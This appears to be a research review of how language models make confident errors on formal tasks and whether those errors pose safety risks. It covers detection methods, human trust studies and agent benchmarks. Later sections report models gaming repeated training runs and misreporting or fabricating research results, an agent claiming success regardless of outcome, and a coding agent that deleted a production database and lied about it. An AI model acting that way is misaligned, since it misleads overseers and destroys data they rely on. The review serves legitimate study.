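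Chen and colleagues found that traces often recovered when the largest disturbance came early, but more often ended in a wrong answer when it came late. This need not contradict the work on early wrong turns, because an error can begin before the largest disturbance. A late disturbance may be a failed attempt to repair an earlier mistake. Chen and colleagues also limited most answers to 128 tokens and took the last number written as the answer, so some of the errors were probably unfinished solutions.

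In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) describe the whole uncertainty curve. They measure uncertainty about the next token and about the model's eventual answer, each in three ways. The first is entropy. The second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token or answer; this value is highest when p is 0.5. The third is how much small changes in the model's parameters would change p, which they use to estimate how well the training data supports the prediction.

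Five numbers summarize each of the six resulting curves: the average near the beginning, middle and end, the slope, and how closely the curve follows a straight line. A classifier uses all 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer is right. The table gives the classifier's AUROC for five models.

| Model | GSM8K | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.758 | 0.550 |
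| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The results are consistent on arithmetic word problems but close to chance for two models on ProntoQA's logic puzzles. Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens, and suggest that a program could use this to restart a failing solution early. Many solutions to grade-school problems are not much longer than that, so for some models the first 300 tokens may be most of the trace. The study doesn't compare the profile with trace length alone, which also helped to predict correctness on GSM8K in Mallappa's data.

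Uncertainty was usually higher and fell less in wrong traces, so the classifier mostly detects uncertainty. The exception was the third measure applied to the final answer, which was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model can reach a wrong answer through poorly supported steps even when its training data seems to support that answer well. This would explain why some errors look certain at the end. However, the interpretation depends on an approximation that they acknowledge nobody can strictly verify.

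### Reading the computation itself

Two steps with the same token probabilities may come from different computations inside the model. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested whether those computations reveal errors. Their method, CRV, works on single reasoning steps of Llama 3.1 8B:

1. They replace one component in every layer of the model with a transcoder, a network trained to give the same output using only a few active features at a time. Some features have a recognizable meaning, such as multiplication.
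2. For each step, they build a graph showing which features influenced each other and the model's output.
3. They describe the graph by numbers such as how many features are active, how strongly they act and how densely they connect.
4. A classifier learns from labeled steps which graphs tend to go with mistakes.

They tested it on true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K. A program labeled the steps in the first two sets, and a larger language model labeled those in GSM8K, with people checking many of the labels. The table shows AUROC by the kind of steps used to train the classifier.

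| Training steps | True-or-false | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the test | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| True-or-false only | – | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic only | 0.616 | – | 0.570 |
| GSM8K only | 0.458 | 0.551 | – |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best rival method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The arithmetic result is the best evidence that a model's internals hold information about errors that its output doesn't. The highest token probability alone had an AUROC of only 0.62 on those steps. But a classifier trained on one kind of problem often did little better than guessing on another, and in two cases did worse. It seems to learn what mistakes look like in one kind of calculation, with no general sign of error to rely on.

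Grünefeld and colleagues report that their profile beats CRV on GSM8K, 0.783 to 0.702, but the figures aren't comparable because the profile predicts whether the final answer is right, while CRV evaluates individual steps.

Even a detector with a fairly good AUROC is also hard to use when errors are rare. Only 0.2% of the true-or-false steps were wrong. To catch 95% of those errors, CRV would have to flag 79% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, it would catch 19 of the 20 errors and raise about 7,900 false alarms. To catch the same share of errors on arithmetic, it would have to flag 37% of the correct steps.

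When Zhao and colleagues plotted the graphs from GSM8K, the wrong steps lay within the range of the right ones, but some right steps lay in a region with no errors. They describe many mistakes as near misses, in which the computation closely resembles a valid one. It may therefore be easier to identify some answers as safe than to identify the wrong ones. In SELFDOUBT, traces without hedges could likewise be identified as safe.

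The researchers also changed the outcome of individual calculations. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early, reaching 105 instead of 147. The classifier flagged the step, and the graph showed an unusually active multiplication feature. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model added first and got the right answer. This shows that the feature helped cause the mistake, though they present only a few such cases.

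CRV was not designed for everyday use, since building the graphs takes too much computation. Zhao and colleagues did not test it separately on the steps where the model was most confident. CRV's success on arithmetic makes it plausible that some confident errors can be detected from the graphs, but doesn't establish how many.

### What a model can learn about its own errors

Another approach is to train a model to predict its own accuracy and then examine what it has learned. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* does this with ten small open models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. Accuracy here means the probability a model gives to the right option. The models predicted it before answering, and answered without reasoning.

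The researchers compared the predictions with accuracy and with output consistency, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. A prediction that follows consistency will be high in both cases.

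On medical questions, the models' predictions mostly followed consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers trained the models on some topics and tested them on others. For Qwen3.5-9B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and the model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The difference seems to come from how familiar the questions were. The arithmetic test problems fell between the training problems in difficulty, while a medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the predictions followed consistency again.

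A model can learn where it tends to make confident errors, much as a teacher learns from marking homework which sums a student gets wrong. On unfamiliar questions, the model relies instead on how settled its answer is. The paper suggests that highly consistent errors may not be detectable from within the model, since it can be as settled on a false answer as on a true one.

The results don't show that confident errors are impossible to tell apart from correct answers. The training rewarded accurate predictions on all questions, and relying on consistency is an easy way to get most of them right. If the training questions had included equal numbers of consistent right and consistent wrong answers, consistency would have been useless, and the models would have had to find another signal or fail. The study also excluded reasoning, which gives a model more chances to produce conflicting evidence.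 Still, any detector that does well on average may have learned only to recognize doubt.

The arithmetic result is more encouraging for formal tasks, because a developer can train a detector on generated sums or logic puzzles similar to those the model will be given. This works less well for a new research problem, since few similar problems have known answers.

### Errors that look like right answers

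The strongest evidence that users can't tell confident errors from correct answers comes from a model that runs on phones and laptops. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, who developed SELFDOUBT, tested the version of Apple's on-device model that outside developers can use. The model has about 3 billion parameters and doesn't give developers token probabilities.

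Of 3,019 short answers to which the model gave at least 80% confidence, only 858 were right. A classifier used 15 features a user could see, including length, readability, hedges and the stated confidence. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57.

Pandey and colleagues call this statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is slightly too strong. The first figure's margin of error runs from 0.525 to 0.571, entirely above the chance level of 0.5, so the features carried a little information. The test showed that the AUROC is below 0.60, the minimum they had set for usefulness. They also say that the model's errors were harder to detect than those of three similar models, although Gemma's figure was lower, at 0.542.

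Most of these answers were to factual questions. In a separate test, the researchers let the model answer more freely and compared several signals on trivia and GSM8K:

| Signal | Runs | Trivia | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the response | 1 | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement between samples | 5 | 0.749 | 0.789 |

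Agreement was clearly the best signal of correctness on both tasks. Response length was somewhat useful on mathematics, where harder problems need more working. The researchers' own hedge-to-verify ratio gave no information beyond length here, although it had done better in larger models that write full reasoning traces.

A program then withheld answers when the five samples disagreed. On 103 factual questions, this removed 54 of 59 wrong answers but also 20 of 44 right ones. Of the 29 answers that remained, 5 were wrong. So for most of this model's "confident" errors, the model stated high confidence but gave inconsistent answers when sampled repeatedly. The five that remained were closer to the errors that no signal that takes little compute can find.

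A much smaller study, *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026), tests whether errors can be detected before they happen, which matters for programs that act on a model's output. A silent commitment failure is a confident error with no detectable sign beforehand. The study included six models and twelve kinds of task, but Ruddell could test only three instruction-following models for such signs. Two showed none. In the third, Phi-3-mini, a detector that tracks changes in the activations gave a warning 57 tokens before the model committed to its answer. When the model sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one, the share of errors detected fell from 100% to 34%.

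Three models are far too few to say how common silent failures are. Another detector might succeed where one finds nothing, and Ruddell doesn't publish the formulas that others would need to check the detector used here. Ruddell also argues that pretraining determines whether a model produces a warning signal, because the signal was 52 times stronger in Phi-3 than in Mistral and barely changed after light fine-tuning. But the two models differ in many ways, and heavier training might have more effect.

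### A test using only confident answers

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare wrong and right answers that a model gives with similarly high confidence. They could generate a very large number of problems, run the model on each 20 times, and keep only the problems where all 20 answers agree and the token probabilities and stated confidence are high. Some of those answers would still be wrong, and researchers would pair each one with a right answer of similar length and probability to the same type of problem. Existing signals would score close to 0.5, the level of chance, on these pairs by design, so any higher score would have to come from a new signal.

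The test would take a lot of computation. If 1% of the unanimous answers are wrong, finding 300 errors requires 30,000 unanimous answers, or 600,000 runs. With 300 pairs, the researchers could measure an AUROC near 0.5 to within about 0.05. Arithmetic, logic puzzles and short programs with exact specifications would suit the test because their answer keys are reliable.

The next step would be to train detectors on some types of problem and test them on others. They could use, for example, the uncertainty profile, the computational graph, or a probe on the activations of the original model or a second one. If a detector that uses only the original model worked on new types of problem, that model would contain general information about its confident errors. If it worked only on familiar types, it would have learned where the model tends to make errors, which would still be useful for a fixed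 set of tasks.

The second model is worth including because it may not share the first model's mistakes, as Tan and colleagues found on trivia and science questions. If the probe on the second model worked on new types of problem and the probe on the first did not, the information needed to tell errors from correct answers would have to come from outside the model that made the errors.

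## Whether confident errors on formal tasks create safety risks

The danger of a confident error depends on how people or programs use the answer and whether anyone checks it first. A counting mistake that leaves one post out of a fence does little harm, but the same mistake in a program that schedules drug doses could leave out the last dose.

Those who see a serious risk argue that confident errors could cause harm in three ways. A person may accept a wrong result because the model states it confidently. An AI agent, which carries out a task by running programs and editing files, may act on a guess when it should have asked someone. And people may rely on wrong proofs, programs and analyses when making decisions about safety, such as whether a bridge design is sound or whether to release a new AI model.

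### What review leaves behind

Suppose an engineering team has a model do 1,000 calculations, and 50 of the results are wrong. The model marks 30 of the wrong results and 100 of the right ones as uncertain. The team reviews these 130 results and accepts the other 870 without review. The accepted results include the remaining 20 errors, which are presented as confidently as the correct results, so 2.3% of the accepted results are wrong.

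A conclusion often rests on several results at once. If errors are independent, the chance that a conclusion based on 20 accepted results contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − 20/870)²⁰ ≈ 0.37

With no review, 5% of the results would be wrong and the chance would be 64% rather than 37%, so the signs of doubt are useful. But reviewing the doubtful results more carefully can't lower the chance further, because every remaining error is in a result that nobody reviews. To bring the chance below 10%, no more than 4 of the 870 unreviewed results could be wrong.

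These figures are invented, but real ones can be similar. In Pandey and colleagues' SELFDOUBT study, between 0.6% and 1.7% of the answers without hedges were wrong, so a conclusion based on 20 such answers would have roughly an 11% to 30% chance of resting on at least one wrong answer.

The weakest assumption in the example is that errors are independent. If the model makes the same mistake in every calculation of one kind, the errors cluster, so most conclusions contain no errors but a few contain many, and those few are more likely to be badly wrong. An error can also be too small to change a conclusion.

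### Why people accept wrong answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. Students who tried them without help got only 47% right. Participants answered all the questions, discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. The researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

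When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the assistant that was always wrong 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38% of the time. Arguments for the right answer were more persuasive only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

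Participants scored close to chance on these questions, so it was reasonable for them to trust an assistant at first. Worryingly, though, they learned nothing about its reliability from five conversations without feedback. On many formal tasks, users can get that feedback by running a program or checking a sum.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short reasoning puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers, even after it had made errors.

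Across the three experiments, participants accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that immediate feedback and a small payment for right answers more than doubled the rate at which people rejected faulty advice, from 20% to 42%, though they still failed to reject most of it.

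Both studies show that people follow wrong advice on reasoning questions. Their main comparisons didn't vary how sure the AI sounded, so they don't show that confident wording was the cause. The researchers also made the AI wrong on purpose, and those errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones a model makes on its own.

### Whether hedging changes what people do

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) did vary the wording. The study first compared how well a model's own probabilities and its readers' estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the chance that its answer was right.

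The models' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that their explanations didn't convey. The comparison probably makes the models look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence. In ordinary use, most answers would be near the top of that range and harder to rank.

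In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. Readers trusted the hedged explanations less, as they should. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence, by reanalyzing only the cases from their second experiment where it happened to match. In those cases, readers' estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers better. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

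This is less surprising given that most participants knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer. When they gave a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A hedge is useful to someone who can check the answer, ask an expert or leave the question open, as people working on formal tasks often can. But when wording matches the model's confidence, a confident error comes with a confident explanation, so matching the wording can't help with the 20 errors in the example.

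More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight medical questions with the help of prepared AI responses, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole response, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or individual words shaded by token probability.

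Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty information. Those who saw scores for each step did less checking, such as searching the web. No display reliably improved accuracy. Shading may have increased agreement because most words in a fluent answer have high probability, so a wrong answer with only a few shaded words may look as if it has passed a check. The displays used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences.

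The wording of a hedge also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but...". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice can make people less willing to say that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate.

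### Agents that should have asked

An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone reads its answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for help when a task lacks essential information. It removes or obscures three to five details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, an agent might have to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told how short a quick stop is. Agents can ask a simulated colleague questions, and it supplies a missing detail when asked about it.

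The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Database: all details given | Database: agent must ask | Software: all details given | Software: agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

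The drop exaggerates how often agents fail to ask, because an agent fails a task if it misses a single detail. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the missing details. The researchers also designed the tasks so that guessing would almost never work. Ordinary requests have fewer gaps and more obvious defaults.

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, however, Claude wrote in its reasoning trace that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Better confidence estimates would not have been enough in those cases, because Claude's stated doubt didn't change what it did.

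Training can improve how models ask about missing details. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a missing detail, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of details it obtained. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa.

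Agents are also poor judges of finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUROC | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
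| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell about equally for right and wrong solutions, so the ranking didn't improve. The instruction may have helped the other two models tell right solutions from wrong ones, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

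An agent that stopped to ask whenever its confidence fell wouldn't do much better. Kaddour and colleagues also collected confidence estimates during the tasks, and Claude's average fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. It fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed.

The reviewing agents could read the code but couldn't run it, which removed the main advantage of a formal task. The study is therefore good evidence against letting a model approve its own code by reading it, but it provides little evidence about agents that can run a full set of tests.

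### Whether models act on their confidence

An accurate confidence estimate makes an agent safer only if it affects what the agent does. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model how confident it was that certain future events would happen, then had it bet on those events at the odds implied by a forecasting site. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the site's odds imply 70%, the model should bet against the event.

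The models bet on the side that matched their confidence at most 79% of the time. The GPT models bet on the wrong side more often than not. Seeing the market price could reasonably move a model's estimate from 60% towards 70%, which would justify a smaller bet but not one on the opposite side. Most models could also bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so trouble with the arithmetic of betting doesn't explain the result.

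In a second test, which included formal tasks, Pal and colleagues told each model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. They scored the models from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the more confident a model was in its answers, the more often it kept them, without exception. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems, every model scored between 0.57 and 1. Scores ranged from −0.16 to 0.99 on a code-execution test and from −0.89 to 0.96 on obscure factual questions.

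Models appear to act on their confidence fairly consistently in school mathematics and less so elsewhere. But the score reflects only the order, so a model could score 1 and still abandon most of its right answers under pressure. Good calibration did not guarantee consistent action in either test.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily lower a model's confidence. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions between pairs of models. After each of three speeches, each model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the last, although two opponents' chances can't add up to more than 100%. In 61.7% of the debates, both models ended at 75% or higher. When models debated copies of themselves and were told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average stated chance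 still rose to 57.1%.

Confidence may have risen partly because each model gave its estimate just after its own latest speech and before seeing its opponent's, so its newest argument was always unanswered. A calibrated model would allow for this. Prasad and Nguyen warn that coding and research agents may likewise persist with flawed reasoning despite contrary evidence. However, a policy debate has no checker, and a failed test is harder to dispute than an opponent's argument.

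### Research results that look better than they are

Companies increasingly use AI to do AI research, including safety research, so a false result could affect how they build or test the next model. Suppose a model writes a program that sends 500 dangerous requests to another model and counts the refusals. If the program counts timed-out requests as refusals, it will still run without an error but make the other model look safer than it is.

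*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a human-developed one from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for training time, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

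Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes even a useless method look good. If a method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will average about 3 points above its true level. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new.

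The transcripts show that both models recognized that the repeated runs would falsely raise their scores, so this was not a simple calibration failure. Fable 5 described the runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6.

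*ResearchGym* (2026) describes behavior closer to plain overconfidence. While trying to improve a learning algorithm, an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was meant to beat. The paper reports that such statements followed changes to the code, not measurements. When results were poor, the agent attributed them to its settings or the length of training instead of questioning its approach.

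The remedy for a confident error depends on its cause. Calibration training can help a model that misjudges its results, but it can't be relied on to help one that has the right information and leaves it out of its report. If training rewards appearing to succeed, a more capable model may also get better at this.

### The case that the risk is small

Formal tasks are the easiest kind of AI work to check. In the example, running a quick check on all 1,000 results would catch errors whether or not the model was confident in them. Much of the evidence that confident errors create safety risks comes from studies in which people or agents had no such check.

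A check covers only what someone has specified, though. Lean can accept a proof of a mistranslated statement, and a program can run without errors while doing the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that operated business software by writing code. The software raised an error when the code was faulty, but seldom when the agent made a bad business decision. The agent almost always reported success.

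Much of the evidence also comes from small or old models. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and the audit of Apple's on-device model and the study of silent commitment failures used small models. This is less true of the research on agents. Kaddour and colleagues, Trinh and colleagues, and Epoch AI all tested leading models of their time, although newer ones have since replaced them.

Accuracy is rising quickly too. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fewer errors mean fewer confident errors, unless the share of errors that are confident rises enough to offset the drop.

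People rely on more of a model's results when the model is more accurate. Even at an error rate of 0.5%, a conclusion based on 20 results has about a 10% chance of resting on at least one wrong result, and one based on 200 results has about a 63% chance. The error rate may also become harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

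The last objection is that a model can give 95% confidence to a wrong sum without deceiving anyone or having a harmful aim. Good calibration also wouldn't make a capable model safe. A model that could accurately predict which of its hacking programs would work would be more useful to a criminal than one that couldn't. Calibration reduces accidents among people who are trying to get things right, but it doesn't protect against misuse or a model with harmful goals.

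### A disagreement about overconfident AI

Researchers concerned with catastrophic risks from AI disagree about whether overconfidence deserves attention. Some consider it a neglected problem that could threaten human survival. They worry that the first AI systems capable of transforming society may build a dangerous technology, or design new institutions, that the systems wrongly believe are safe, with disastrous results. This could happen even if the systems had no harmful aim, and overconfidence seems to these researchers a more natural flaw for an AI to have than a fully developed plan to deceive.

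Others reply that an AI capable enough to be dangerous would notice its overconfidence after a few mistakes and work out how to correct for it. On this view, overconfidence is a minor weakness of less capable systems and has little to do with catastrophic risks.

The first group answers that noticing a flaw isn't the same as being able to fix it. Very successful people are often not especially well calibrated, and an AI might be unable to correct its overconfidence without losing other abilities. If the first system able to cause great harm has this flaw, it doesn't help that a later system wouldn't have it. However, an overconfident AI with harmful aims is also more likely to attempt something that fails, which would warn people.

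Much of this disagreement depends on feedback, because an AI can learn from its mistakes only if it finds out about them. It often can find out on formal tasks, though calibration training carries over only partly to unfamiliar problems. A decision to rely on a new safety technique may give no feedback until it is too late, and skill at judging answers on formal tasks may not carry over to it. The argument that a capable system would correct itself is therefore most convincing for formal tasks and least convincing for the large, one-time decisions that worry those who see a safety risk.

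### Known harm and inferred harm

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 news report about a coding agent that wiped a company's production database and then lied about it. The incident shows the danger of letting an agent change important data without approval, but it doesn't show that miscalibrated confidence was the cause.

The experiments show that people follow wrong advice on reasoning questions, agents fail to ask for missing information, and models overstate their research results. These behaviors could lead to harm, but none of the studies traces a confident error in a proof, calculation or program to a decision that hurt someone. The link between such errors and actual harm is therefore an inference, which is reasonable for work that nobody checks but weak where a complete automatic check exists.

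Organizations that already rely on AI for formal work could test directly whether confident errors create safety risks. They would record each result with its signs of confidence, then have experts recheck a random sample of the results that were accepted without review. In the example, rechecking 200 of the 870 accepted results would uncover four or five of the 20 errors on average, with less than a 1% chance of missing all of them. The organizations would then trace each error they found to see whether a later check caught it, whether it changed a decision and what the consequences were.

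A controlled experiment could test whether a model's confident wording causes more of its errors to go uncaught. Engineers would work on realistic programs and calculations containing the model's own mistakes, using their usual checking tools. Some would see the model's ordinary wording, others calibrated confidence, and others no sign of confidence. If more errors went uncaught with confident wording, and calibrated confidence reduced them, better calibration would improve safety. If the tools caught nearly all the errors in every group, money would be better spent on checking.
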